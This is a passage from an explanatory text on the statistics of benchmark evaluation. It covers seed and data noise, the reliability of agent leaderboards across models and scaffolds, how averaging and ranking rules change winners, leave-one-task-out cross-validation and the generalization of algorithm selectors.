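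Averaging repeated answers can still greatly reduce uncertainty. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang used about 1,000 answers per problem. For most pairs of models, the standard error from data noise was less than half of that from prediction noise, so averaging over answers removed most of the uncertainty. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, if researchers use one answer per problem and treat the models' scores as independent, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging many answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

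The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its answers. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2. The total noise was similar at both settings, so the lower temperature made repeated runs agree more closely without making the comparison more certain.

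Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, an AI agent benchmark with fewer than 100 problems, for basing its confidence intervals only on prediction noise and leaving out uncertainty from the choice of problems.

When a model answers 100 questions, it makes fresh random choices for each one, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. But a new training seed changes the whole model and can raise or lower its results on many questions together. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. The pairs showed significant differences more often than chance would explain on NQ, a question-answering benchmark, but less often than expected on HellaSwag, another benchmark. So if researchers train one model with each of two methods, a significant difference may be real for those two models but due to the training seeds rather than the methods.

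### Why repeated trials leave a minimum error

The robot study by Gläßer and colleagues shows the limit of repetition most directly. Suppose a robot visits K scenes and makes J attempts at each door or drawer. The variance of its average success rate has the same form as the variance derived earlier for the task-population average, with scenes as tasks and attempts as seeds:

(σ²ₛ + B/J) / K

Here σ²ₛ is the variance of the robot's true success rate from scene to scene, and B is the noise from single attempts. Extra attempts can't bring the total below σ²ₛ/K. For example, if success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points across scenes, six scenes leave a standard error of at least 8.2 points, no matter how many attempts the robot makes. With 24 scenes, the minimum is 4.1 points.

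The researchers tested two robots, Spot and Stretch 3, in labs in two countries. They made 568 attempts, including 376 at drawers, but the drawer attempts covered only six scenes for Spot and eight for Stretch. On the scenes that both robots faced, Spot opened 93% of drawers and Stretch 58%. But in smaller subsets of scenes, Spot's success rate ranged from 65% to 100% and Stretch's from 51% to 71%. Someone who had tested Spot on its worst subset and Stretch on its best would have wrongly ranked Stretch above Spot.

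Across all scenes, Spot led by 24 points on drawers, just above the 23-point difference that the study could reliably detect. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many scenes.

Gläßer and colleagues suggest that testing both robots in the same scenes would eliminate the minimum error in their comparison. They assume that a difficult scene is equally difficult for both robots, meaning there is no method-by-task interaction. But the robots differ in their arms, movement and software, so some interaction seems likely, and it would leave a minimum variance of τ²/K.

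### Errors that more seeds prevent and errors they leave

Running enough seeds can stop researchers from mistaking a lucky run for a better method, as long as each seed repeats the choices that matter. But more seeds cannot correct a mistake that affects every run. When Tomilin and colleagues changed a single training setting from 0.3 to 0.1 on one *CRAX* task, the rewards of three algorithms rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, overtaking an algorithm that had scored higher than them. Extra seeds at the old setting would only have made the old ranking look more certain.

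The scoring rule can also be wrong. Chanin found that, at least at some settings, autoencoders scored lower on two families of metrics the longer they trained. Averaging over seeds would make those scores more precise without making them better measures of quality.

Resampling test questions also misses some sources of variation. In *VANTAGE-Bench*, a test of how well AI models understand footage from fixed cameras, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) report intervals that account for the choice of test items. They note that the intervals do not cover how much a score might change with a different prompt or different settings for generating answers.

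Seeds are also useful for finding out whether two methods really change places from one task to another. Henderson and colleagues compared four algorithms on four simulated robots. Two of the algorithms earned these average rewards:

| Robot | DDPG | TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 1,255 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,965 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 3,072 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 214 |

Of the four algorithms, DDPG came first and TRPO last on HalfCheetah, and the two swapped places on the other three robots. The 95% intervals for DDPG and TRPO did not overlap on any robot. Intervals from so few runs are probably too narrow, but the gaps are large enough that seed noise is unlikely to explain them.

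The average reward over the four robots is 2,071 for DDPG and 1,876 for TRPO, because DDPG's lead on HalfCheetah is larger than its three losses combined. With 100 seeds, the researchers would know these averages more precisely, but someone with a fifth robot would still have to work out whether it is more like HalfCheetah or the other three.

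## How much method rankings change from task to task

Two methods change places more often when the difference between them varies widely across tasks compared with its average. Hardy and colleagues estimated both the variation and the average for AI agents in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026). An agent combines a language model with a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools, keeps track of what has happened and turns the model's output into actions. The same model can run in several scaffolds.

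The study covers 22 benchmarks from two collections, but most of its data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by researchers at Princeton University. This leaderboard has 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. The tasks include fixing software bugs, changing flight bookings for simulated customers and reproducing the results of scientific papers. Each run either succeeds or fails. Many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing. Only nine models appear on all nine benchmarks, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark.

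A model's rank on one of these benchmarks is a poor guide to its rank on another. Hardy and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Across the 36 pairs of benchmarks, tau ranges from −0.40 to 0.59 and averages 0.22. Ignoring ties, this average means that two models keep their order from one benchmark to another about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement is noise, and some arises because the benchmarks use different scaffolds.

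### Models, scaffolds and tasks

To separate these sources, Hardy and colleagues wrote the log-odds of success as a sum of terms. (Log-odds are 0 for a 50% chance of success and about 1.1 for a 75% chance.) The term for a model raises or lowers its chances everywhere. The model-by-task term applies to one model on one task, and there are similar terms for the other combinations. They fitted this sum with several statistical methods, two of which gave these shares of the total variance:

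| Source | Bayesian fit | Frequentist fit |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| Task within a benchmark | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| Scaffold by task | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Model by task | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Scaffold | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Model | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Scaffold by benchmark | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Model by scaffold by benchmark | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Model by benchmark | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Model by scaffold | 0.8% | 0.9% |
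| Everything else, including luck in a single run | 16.8% | 23.6% |

The first two rows measure difficulty, which cancels out when two models are compared on the same tasks. In the Bayesian fit, which Hardy and colleagues prefer, the model-by-task term is larger than the model term (4.0% against 3.2%), and the scaffold-by-task term is larger than the scaffold term (5.5% against 4.0%). They conclude that a developer should ideally choose a model and a scaffold for each new task rather than once for a whole benchmark. A new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score.

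The evidence that rankings change from task to task is stronger for scaffolds than for models. In the frequentist fit, the scaffold-by-task term is still more than twice the scaffold term, but the model-by-task term is almost zero. The data are inconclusive because the leaderboard rarely repeats a run, and about a third of the model-task combinations occur only once.

The fitted terms still allow a rough estimate of how often the better model does worse on a task. Suppose two models have a lasting difference of 1.1 in log-odds, one standard deviation of the difference between two random models, and both run in the same new scaffold on one task from a new benchmark. In the Bayesian fit, the terms that can change their order have a combined standard deviation of about 1.7, so the model that is better overall has about a 26% chance of being truly worse on that task. The frequentist fit gives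 20%.

For someone with hundreds of similar tasks, such as all the bugs in one company's software, a reversal is slightly less likely because the model-by-task terms average out. Differences in how well each model suits that kind of work and that scaffold remain, and they leave the chance of a reversal at 18% in the Bayesian fit and 19% in the frequentist fit.

### Why more tasks may not make a leaderboard reliable

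Hardy and colleagues define a leaderboard's *reliability* as the share of the variance in the models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models, after removing effects that shift every model equally. With b benchmarks and s scaffolds, and an unlimited number of tasks, it is:

M / (M + MB/b + MS/s + MBS/(bs))

M is the variance of the lasting differences between models. MB, MS and MBS are the variances of the model-by-benchmark, model-by-scaffold and three-way terms. The number of tasks does not appear, because more tasks from the same benchmark in the same scaffold repeat the same MB, MS and MBS effects.

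In the Bayesian fit, reliability with one benchmark and one scaffold is at most 0.608 / (0.608 + 0.270 + 0.130 + 0.303) = 0.46, so more than half of the variance would not carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds. With nine benchmarks, the limit rises to 0.76. Hardy and colleagues also account for having a limited number of tasks, and project reliabilities of about 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for the same number of tasks spread over nine.

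They also estimated separately how reliably each benchmark ranks models across scaffolds. The estimates run from 0.15 to 0.84. The lowest is for Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, where unlimited tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. More tasks would help little there because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of scaffold rather than the choice of tasks. The largest gain from unlimited tasks on any benchmark would be about 0.10, for the airline customer-service test, which has 50 tasks.

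If a leaderboard is meant to rank complete agents, each with a fixed scaffold, the scaffold's effect is part of what it should measure, and reliability rises to between 0.935 and 0.994. These values are for averages over many tasks. For the airline test, reliability is 0.944 with 50 tasks, but the same formula gives only 0.25 for a single task attempted once. The agents' true averages would therefore explain only about a quarter of the variation between them on one further task. The rest includes luck in that attempt and the agents' real strengths and weaknesses on that task.

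### Lasting differences or seed noise?

Repeated training runs can show whether a method's advantage on a task recurs. In *Where Do Human-to-Robot Transfer Gains Come From?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms on 20 tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button. Before its robot training, the control network learned from recordings of people using their hands. The methods differ in which recordings the network used or how it used them. Li and colleagues trained each method with three seeds and tested every trained network 144 times on each task.

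They then made 12 comparisons between pairs of methods. For each task, they predicted the paired difference in one seed from the average difference on the same task in the other two seeds. They also predicted it from the average difference over all 20 tasks in those two seeds. If the methods' advantages on particular tasks persist across seeds, the same-task prediction should have smaller errors. Each comparison gave 60 predictions, from 20 tasks and three held-out seeds.

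In the table below, "selected" recordings are the ones whose training signal best matched the robot tasks, and "low-error" recordings are the ones an earlier network predicted well. "Routing" gives each robot task its own small set of extra weights. The last column is the mean squared error of the overall average minus that of the same-task prediction, so a positive number means the same-task prediction had the lower error.

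| Comparison (first minus second) | Average difference (points) | Advantage of same-task prediction (points²) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected 5,000 − random 5,000 | +0.60 | −359.4 |
| Selected 5,000 − low-error 5,000 | +7.88 | −111.0 |
| Selected 5,000 − all 40,000 | +4.29 | −57.2 |
| Random 5,000 − all 40,000 | +3.69 | +107.0 |
| Low-error 5,000 − random 5,000 | −7.28 | +89.6 |
| All 40,000, longer training − all 40,000 | +0.29 | −307.5 |
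| Selected 5,000 − all 40,000, longer training | +4.00 | −264.5 |
| Selected 1,250 − random 1,250 | +0.45 | −110.3 |
| Selected 1,250 − random 5,000 | −3.34 | −60.9 |
| Random 1,250 − random 5,000 | −3.80 | −307.9 |
| Task-matched routing − no routing | +1.85 | −21.9 |
| Task-matched routing − random routing | +1.44 | −131.3 |

The same-task prediction did better in only two of the 12 comparisons. In the other ten, a third prediction, based on how difficult each task was for the second method, also beat the same-task prediction. So even for a task already in the benchmark, two earlier results on that task were usually a worse guide than the average over all 20.

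This does not prove that the methods' advantages are the same on every task. In the notation used earlier, the same-task prediction has an expected squared error of σ² + σ²/2, because both the result and the two-seed average contain seed noise. The overall average has an expected squared error of about σ² + τ², so the same-task prediction is more accurate only if τ² is larger than σ²/2. A negative number in the table suggests that seed noise was too large for two seeds to reveal any differences between tasks.

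The noise seems to have been very large. A result of −359 in the first comparison implies that σ was at least 27 percentage points. Chance in the 144 attempts would account for about 6 points at most, so nearly all of the noise must come from retraining.

The order of the tasks can also repeat even when the sizes of the differences change. When Li and colleagues compared 1,250 selected recordings with 1,250 random ones, the rank correlation between predicted and actual differences was between 0.31 and 0.66 for every held-out seed. The same-task prediction still had larger errors than the overall average because it exaggerated the differences. Moving each task's estimate partway toward the overall average would reduce this exaggeration.

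Li and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They planned it after seeing the original results but before calculating these errors. The 12 comparisons share many of the same runs, and there are only three seeds. Every 95% interval for an average difference includes zero. For the first comparison, the interval runs from −13 to +14 points.

### Variation in scores and variation in differences

*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) reports how much of the variance in each method's scores comes from differences between tasks, and how much comes from settings, training seeds and test episodes. The methods are Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and six variants of it. The researchers made about 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks, with many randomly chosen settings for each method.

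On the seven tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to drive a motor, differences between tasks made up about 75% of the variance for methods that learn from one step at a time. The share was 24% to 45% for variants that learn from several steps at once. On the seven tasks where the agent picks from a short list of actions, the variants that learn from several steps had the larger share. Kleuker and colleagues interpret a smaller share to mean that a method's performance depends less on the task.

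These shares describe the scores of one method. Measuring how often two methods change places requires the paired differences between their scores on each task. Suppose A scores 90, 50 and 10 on three tasks and B scores 88, 48 and 8. Almost all the variation in each method's scores lies between tasks, but A leads by 2 points on every task, so τ is zero. If instead A scores 60 and 40 on two tasks and B scores 40 and 60, the two methods' scores have the same spread between tasks, but A wins the first task and B wins the second.

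Another measure in the same study is closer to a user's problem. It is the score lost by using the best single combination of settings for all tasks instead of the best combination for each task. If each combination counts as a separate method, this loss is a form of average regret. On the continuous tasks, it was about 18% of the best attainable score for Soft Actor-Critic, 14% for the strongest variant and 38% for PPO, another popular algorithm. These figures are probably too high because each combination had only a few training runs per task, so the best of about 64 combinations scored well partly by luck.

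### Thousands of language models on six benchmarks

Lasting differences between methods are easier to see when the methods vary widely. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested language models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. It grouped the models by architecture, by contributor (roughly, who submitted the model) and by deployment type, such as chat models.

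Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance in scores. Effects that stay the same for a model across all six benchmarks accounted for about 27%, of which 8.6% came from the contributor, 4.2% from architecture, 1.9% from deployment type, and the rest from combinations of these three characteristics. Effects that change from one benchmark to another accounted for about 15%. The last 15% mixes noise with the most complex interaction, and how much comes from each is unknown.

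*AI Cartography* also found a strong general ability that raises scores on all six benchmarks and increases with model size. But some training choices appear to help on one benchmark and hurt on another. After allowing for general ability, size and contributor, models tuned to follow instructions did better on IFEval, which tests that skill, and worse on MuSR, a reasoning test, though the estimate for MuSR was much less stable.

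Ranking the models by estimated general ability instead of average score changed their order only moderately (rank correlation 0.86). About 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% remained in that group. Both rankings summarize the same six benchmarks, so comparing them does not measure success on a new task. Still, the result suggests that a leaderboard can identify a group of good models much more reliably than it can the best one.

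### How the averaging rule changes the winner

Suppose method A's score minus method B's is +1, +1 and −5 on three tasks. A scores higher on two of the three tasks, so it has the better average rank, and the median difference is +1. But the mean difference is −1, so B has the higher average score.

The mean depends on the scale of each task's scores. If scores range over 2 points on the first two tasks and 20 on the third, dividing the differences by these ranges gives +0.5, +0.5 and −0.25, so A now has the higher mean as well.

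Rescaling also reverses the order of DDPG and TRPO in Henderson and colleagues' robot experiments. DDPG had the higher average reward, although TRPO scored higher on three of the four robots. Dividing both methods' rewards on each robot by the higher of the two gives TRPO an average of 0.81 and DDPG an average of 0.55.

A leaderboard can also adjust its scores for which benchmarks and scaffolds each model was tested with. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* compared how well adjusted scores and plain averages predicted model rankings on four outside benchmarks. Kendall's tau averaged 0.79 for the adjusted scores and 0.46 for the plain averages. The adjusted scores did better on all four benchmarks, but with only 6 to 20 models in each comparison, no single difference was statistically significant.

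### How the task list and the competitors change the winner

Benchmark designers can also change the winner by choosing different tasks. In the running example, three of the ten tasks can be chosen in 120 ways. A has the higher average in 109 of them, B in 6, and the other 5 are ties. The result depends more on the choice of tasks when the methods' averages are closer. If A scored 1.5 points lower on every task, it would still lead by 0.5 points on average over all ten, but B would win 43 of the 120 three-task benchmarks.

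In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues showed on several popular benchmarks that choosing different tasks could substantially change how the same methods compared. A method might therefore become popular partly because the standard benchmark happened to suit it.

Hardy and colleagues' agent data show a similar effect on a smaller scale. The researchers repeatedly drew a random subset of tasks from each of the nine benchmarks and ranked the models again. The top model was the same as in the full data in 64% of 500 draws with five tasks per benchmark, 83% with 15 tasks, and 99% with 30. The subsets all came from the same nine benchmarks, so these figures do not show how often the top model would stay the same on new benchmarks.

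Adding competitors can change which of two methods has the better average rank, even when the tasks and both methods' scores stay the same. In the earlier example, where A's scores differ from B's by +1, +1 and −5, A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Suppose methods C and D are added, and both lose to A and B on the first two tasks but score between them on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2.0. B's ranks stay at 2, 2 and 1, so B now leads.

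*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats tasks as voters and models as candidates, and applies Arrow's theorem from the theory of elections. The theorem implies that, with three or more models, no rule for combining task rankings can always satisfy a few reasonable conditions, one of which is that the order of two models should not depend on a third. In the paper's experiments on 18 benchmarks, the more the rankings differed between tasks, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall result.

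When scores are averaged on a fixed scale, adding a method C cannot change the order of A and B, because the mean difference between them does not involve C. Adding C can change the order if the scale depends on the best and worst methods in the comparison. Choosing a scale also means deciding how much a point on each task is worth, which ranks leave out.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried to reduce the disagreement between tasks by giving 61 language models the same additional training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The rankings then agreed much more closely across benchmarks, which suggests that unequal preparation had caused much of the disagreement. This result is more useful to someone who plans to train a model on their own task than to someone who will use one without further training.

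### When the average predicts well

If the true differences are normally distributed over tasks, the chance that the method with the better average is worse on a new task depends only on the ratio of d to τ:

| Average difference divided by between-task spread | Chance that the better method on average is worse on a new task |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

The ratio in the running example is about 0.8. A small average difference can be a more reliable guide than a large one if it varies much less from task to task.

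Some methods do rank near the top on almost every task. In Kleuker and colleagues' experiments, a variant that reuses stored experience and learns from several steps at once scored best on nine of the 14 tasks and never ranked below fourth when each method used its best settings. When they ranked the methods by typical score over many settings instead, the variant was still first or second on every continuous task, but seventh on MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. A user who can tune the settings therefore has better reason to trust this variant's average than one who can't.

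A benchmark's reliability also depends on how much the methods tested on it differ in strength. CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published results, had the highest reliability of the nine agent benchmarks, at 0.84, and its models had the widest range of accuracies. Hardy and colleagues point out that it would be less reliable if all its models were of similar strength. An average can therefore separate a strong model from a weak one but give little help in choosing between the top two.

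Averages can be especially useful for ruling methods out. In *AI Cartography*, 64% of the models in the bottom 1% by average score were also in the bottom 1% by general ability, but only one model in the top 1% by average score was also in the top 1% by general ability. A user with a new task can often drop the methods that trail on nearly every benchmark task and test only the few that remain.

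## Choosing a method by cross-validation over past tasks

A user could choose the method with the highest average, the best average rank, or the best average over tasks that resemble the new one. Researchers can compare such rules by *leave-one-task-out* cross-validation. They treat each past task in turn as new, apply each rule to the results on the other tasks, and measure how much worse the chosen method does than the best method on the held-out task.

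### The procedure, step by step

Starting from a table of scores for every method on every task, the researchers:

1. hide all the results on task 1;
2. apply the rule to the remaining tasks and note which method it chooses;
3. uncover task 1 and record the regret, the score lost by not using the best method there;
4. repeat this for each of the other tasks;
5. report the mean regret and the largest regret.

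In the running example, A has the higher average whichever task the researchers hide, so the rule "take the best average" always chooses A. Its mean regret is 0.4 points, as calculated earlier, and its largest regret is 2 points, on task 10.

The result can look odd when two methods are almost tied. Suppose A scored 1.8 points lower on every task, which would cut its average lead to 0.2 points. When task 1, 2 or 3 is hidden, B now has the higher average on the other nine, so the rule picks B on exactly the three tasks where B loses by the most. The mean regret is 2.0 points, compared with 1.0 for always using A and 1.2 for always using B. A high regret may therefore mean only that the benchmark cannot separate the methods. If the tasks are exchangeable, such accidents average out over many benchmarks, and the mean regret is an unbiased estimate of the rule's expected regret on a new task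 when the choice is based on one task fewer. But a research team has only one benchmark, so its estimate is noisy.

Seed noise also inflates the regret, because the method with the highest score on the hidden task may have scored that high partly by luck. Researchers with enough seeds can use some to identify the best method and the others to measure how much lower the chosen method scores.

Ordinary cross-validation splits the examples within one task. With 1,000 labelled e-mails from one mailbox, a researcher might train a junk-mail filter on 900, test it on the other 100, and repeat with a different 100 each time. The result estimates how well the filter will do on further e-mails from that mailbox, but not how results vary between mailboxes. A benchmark may use ordinary cross-validation to produce each score in its table, and then leave-one-task-out cross-validation, which hides the whole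 column of scores for one task. A user with plenty of labelled examples from the target task can compare the methods directly by running ordinary cross-validation on those examples.

### What the number of tasks can guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives a guarantee for choosing the method with the lowest average loss. The guarantee holds if the T benchmark tasks are independent draws from the task population and every loss lies between 0 and 1, as the share of wrong answers does.

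For a single method, the inequality limits the chance that its average loss on the benchmark differs from its average over the population by more than some amount ε. That chance is at most 2e^(−2Tε²). With M methods, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most M times as large. Setting this total equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2T))

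So with probability at least 1 − δ, every method's average loss on the benchmark is within ε of its average loss over the population. In the worst case, the benchmark average is ε too low for the chosen method and ε too high for the best one. The chosen method's average loss over the population therefore exceeds the best method's by at most 2ε, or 2√(ln(2M/δ) / (2T)).

With δ = 0.05, the limits are:

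| Independent tasks | 2 methods | 10 methods | 100 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With ten methods and 20 tasks, the choice is guaranteed to lose at most 77 percentage points of accuracy on average, which is of no practical use. With 1,000 tasks the limit falls to 11 points, and lowering it to 2 points would take about 30,000 tasks. Adding methods weakens the guarantee much less than losing tasks does, because the limit depends on the number of methods only through its logarithm.

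The real excess is usually far smaller than these limits, because the limits must hold for any distribution of losses between 0 and 1. For two methods and ten tasks, the limit is 94 points. The earlier interval for A's average lead over the task population, [0.1, 3.9], was much narrower because it used the observed spread of the differences and assumed that they follow a normal distribution. Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent. In the earlier example, ten tasks in two families were equivalent to only about 3.3 independent tasks, so the guarantee would be weaker.

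Even with unlimited tasks, the guarantee covers only the average loss over the population, not the loss on any one target task. Suppose method A has a loss of 0 on nine tenths of the tasks and 1 on the rest, while method B has a loss of 0.5 on every task. A's average loss is 0.1 and B's is 0.5, so with enough tasks the rule will almost certainly choose A, and its excess average loss will be zero. But one user in ten will have a task on which A has the maximum loss of 1, twice the loss B would have had.

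### Predicting the ranking on a new video

Piérard, Deliège and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology to Evaluate Strategies Predicting Rankings on Unseen Domains*, used this procedure to predict whole rankings rather than only the winner. Their methods were 40 programs for background subtraction, which separates moving objects in a video from the scene behind them. The tasks were 53 videos in 11 categories, such as bad weather, night scenes and a shaking camera. They hid one video at a time and tested 30 strategies for predicting how the 40 programs would rank on it.

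The rankings differed greatly between videos. Kendall's tau averaged about 0.25 over pairs of videos, close to the 0.22 that Hardy and colleagues found between agent benchmarks. A program that beats another on one randomly chosen video therefore has about a 62.5% chance of beating it on a second. Some pairs of videos had negatively correlated rankings.

The best strategy depended partly on which errors a user minds most, such as missed intruders or false alarms, so Piérard and colleagues repeated the comparison over the whole range of such preferences. In one experiment with ten strategies, averaging each program's rank over the other videos in the same category gave the highest mean correlation for 83.8% of that range. For most preferences, using only videos from the same category also gave the best worst case.

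This is good evidence that the categories matter, because the category average usually predicted better despite using far fewer videos. A category has only about five videos on average, so its average used about four, compared with 52 for the overall average. The 83.8% measures how often this strategy came first, not how much it raised the correlation. Piérard and colleagues conclude that predicting these rankings is far from solved.

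One of their strategies broke the rule of hiding the target. It used the overall ranking from the website that hosts the videos, which already includes results on the supposedly new video. They warn that the strategy's results could therefore be too optimistic.

### One statistical test or a short list

The drawback of relying on a single method is clearer in *Power Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data* (Rolke, 2026). The methods are goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether data could come from a given distribution, and two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of data could come from the same distribution. Each task is a simulated case in which the distributions differ, and a test's score is its *power*, the percentage of simulations in which it detects the difference. Rolke designed the cases so that the best test would usually have a power of about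 80%.

Rolke hid one case at a time and calculated the regret of the single test with the highest mean power. He did the same for a short list, the smallest set of tests that included, for every case not hidden, at least one with 90% or more of the best test's power. The losses are in percentage points of power:

| Problem and data | Cases | Mean loss with one test | Tests on the short list | Mean loss with the list | Worst loss with the list |
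|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness of fit, continuous | 120 | 11.6 | 6 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Goodness of fit, discrete | 120 | 12.3 | 6 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Two samples, continuous | 100 | 9.3 | 4 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Two samples, discrete | 100 | 5.7 | 3 | 2.1 | 9 |

The comparison is biased in favour of the list, because it uses the loss of the best test on the list, and a user does not know in advance which test that is. Someone who runs all six has to correct for having six chances to find a difference, which reduces power somewhat. Rolke's software includes such a correction, but the losses in the table were calculated without it. The table therefore shows only that the list nearly always contains a good test.

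The loss in a single case can be much larger than the mean loss. On continuous goodness-of-fit problems, the ZC test had the highest mean power, at 69%. But when the data came from a uniform distribution with a narrow bump in the middle, its power was only 18%, compared with 83% for Watson's test, a loss of 65 points. ZC gives most weight to the tails of a distribution, where a bump in the middle changes almost nothing. A user who expects such a bump has a reason to prefer Watson's test, even though ZC has the higher mean power.

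The best list also depends on the goal. For discrete two-sample problems, the three tests with the highest mean power lost 0.8 points on average, compared with 2.1 for the short list. Rolke built the short list to avoid a serious failure in any single case, rather than to minimize the mean loss.

In at least 99% of cases, leaving out the case did not change the short list. This stability is partly due to the design. Most of the cases come from 20 distributions, each of which Rolke altered in four ways, so leaving out one case often keeps three similar ones in the data. Rolke says that leave-one-out therefore probably overstates somewhat how well the lists would work on new problems. Leaving out all the cases from one distribution together would be a stricter test.

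### Choosing by the features of a task

Categories are a simple way to describe a task. Researchers in *algorithm selection* go further and train a model that uses measured features of each task to choose a method. In the earlier notation, they try to predict v, the new task's departure from the population average.

The possible gain from selecting a method for each task can be large. *ASlib* (2015), a library of data for comparing selectors, describes a competition between programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. The best of the 35 programs solved 77% of 300 problems, but choosing the best program for each problem would have solved 92%. *Comparing Algorithm Selection Approaches on Black-Box Optimization Problems* (2023) calls the method with the best average the "single best solver" and an imaginary perfect selector the "virtual best solver". The gap between the two is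 the average regret of always using the single best solver, so it is the most that any selector could gain. *ASlib* reports that selectors can nearly close this gap.

Much of the evidence on whether selectors work on new tasks comes from black-box optimization. Here an algorithm searches for the lowest value of a function by trying different inputs, without knowing the formula. A typical selector works as follows:

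1. For each training function, evaluate a sample of inputs and summarize the results as features, such as how rugged the function looks. Researchers call this exploratory landscape analysis.
2. Run every algorithm on every training function.
3. Train a model to predict each algorithm's performance from the features.
4. Measure the same features on a new function and choose the algorithm with the best predicted performance.

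In *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, Petelin and Cenikj (2025) showed that the way researchers hide tasks can determine whether such a selector appears to work. They used BBOB, a standard suite of 24 functions. Each function comes in many versions, mostly shifted or otherwise transformed copies. They took 15 versions of each function and trained models to rank five algorithms. They measured error as the share of algorithm pairs that a model put in the wrong order.

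First they held out some versions of every function and trained on the others. Ranking the algorithms by their average rank gave an error of about 0.3, and using landscape features reduced it to about 0.1. But a set of nearly meaningless statistics, such as the mean sine of the function's values, gave about 0.13. A model given only the identity of the function, out of 24, had the lowest error, 0.05. The models could succeed by matching a function to one in the training data and using the algorithms' past results on it.

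Then they hid all the versions of a function at once. The landscape features, the meaningless statistics and the function's label now did about as well as the plain average rank, so the features' apparent advantage disappeared. Only this second result is relevant to a user whose problem is really new. In general, researchers should hide near-copies of a task along with the task itself.

A selector's results also vary with its random seed. *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) points out that earlier studies in this field ran each selector only once.

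### Moving a selector to another suite

Even when whole functions are hidden, they come from the same suite as the training functions, with the same designers and conventions. A user's problem may differ more than that. In *Per-run Algorithm Selection with Warm-starting using Trajectory-based Features*, Kostovska, Jankovic and colleagues (2022) trained selectors on BBOB that first run one algorithm for a short time and then decide whether to switch to another. On hidden versions of the BBOB functions, a selector using landscape features did almost as well as always picking the best algorithm for each function. But the training data included other versions of the same functions, an arrangement that Petelin and Cenikj criticize. The selector failed to generalize when Kostovska and colleagues tested it on YABBOB, a suite from a different software package, as Nikolikj, Cenikj and colleagues (2023)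 recount in *Assessing the Generalizability of a Performance Predictive Model*.

Nikolikj and colleagues looked for a way to predict such failures. They grouped functions from BBOB and four suites from the CEC optimization competitions into 13 clusters with similar features. About 71% of the BBOB functions fell in clusters that contained no CEC functions. A model trained on BBOB to predict one algorithm's performance had larger errors on all four CEC suites. They then built five artificial suites with nearly the same mix of features, and models trained on one suite were almost as accurate on the others. For one algorithm, training errors were between 0.03 and 0.08, and test errors were slightly higher. A model trained on functions from a single cluster had errors of up to about 0.24 on the five suites.

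A follow-up, *Generalization Ability of Feature-based Performance Prediction Models* (Nikolikj, Kostovska and colleagues, 2024), also found that predictions tend to generalize when the two suites have statistically similar features. A user can check this similarity before running any algorithm. But it means only that errors on the new suite should be about as large as those on the old one, and those may already be large. Two functions with similar features can also favour different algorithms if the features don't capture the properties that affect performance.

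The newest test includes practical problems. In *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026) trained selectors on one of four suites and tested them on the others. Two suites were academic (BBOB and CEC), one involved planning a robot's movements, and one involved planning drone flights around obstacles. Each selector chose among eight algorithms and was compared with always using the algorithm that had the best average on the training suite. The score was 1 for always choosing the best algorithm and 0 for always choosing the worst.

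The simple rule can fail badly when the new task comes from a different suite than the past tasks. On robot problems with six variables, an algorithm called APGSK-IMODE did far better than the other seven, although it was usually among the weakest elsewhere. Applying the rule to the academic suites would have led to a different choice, EBOwithCMAR.

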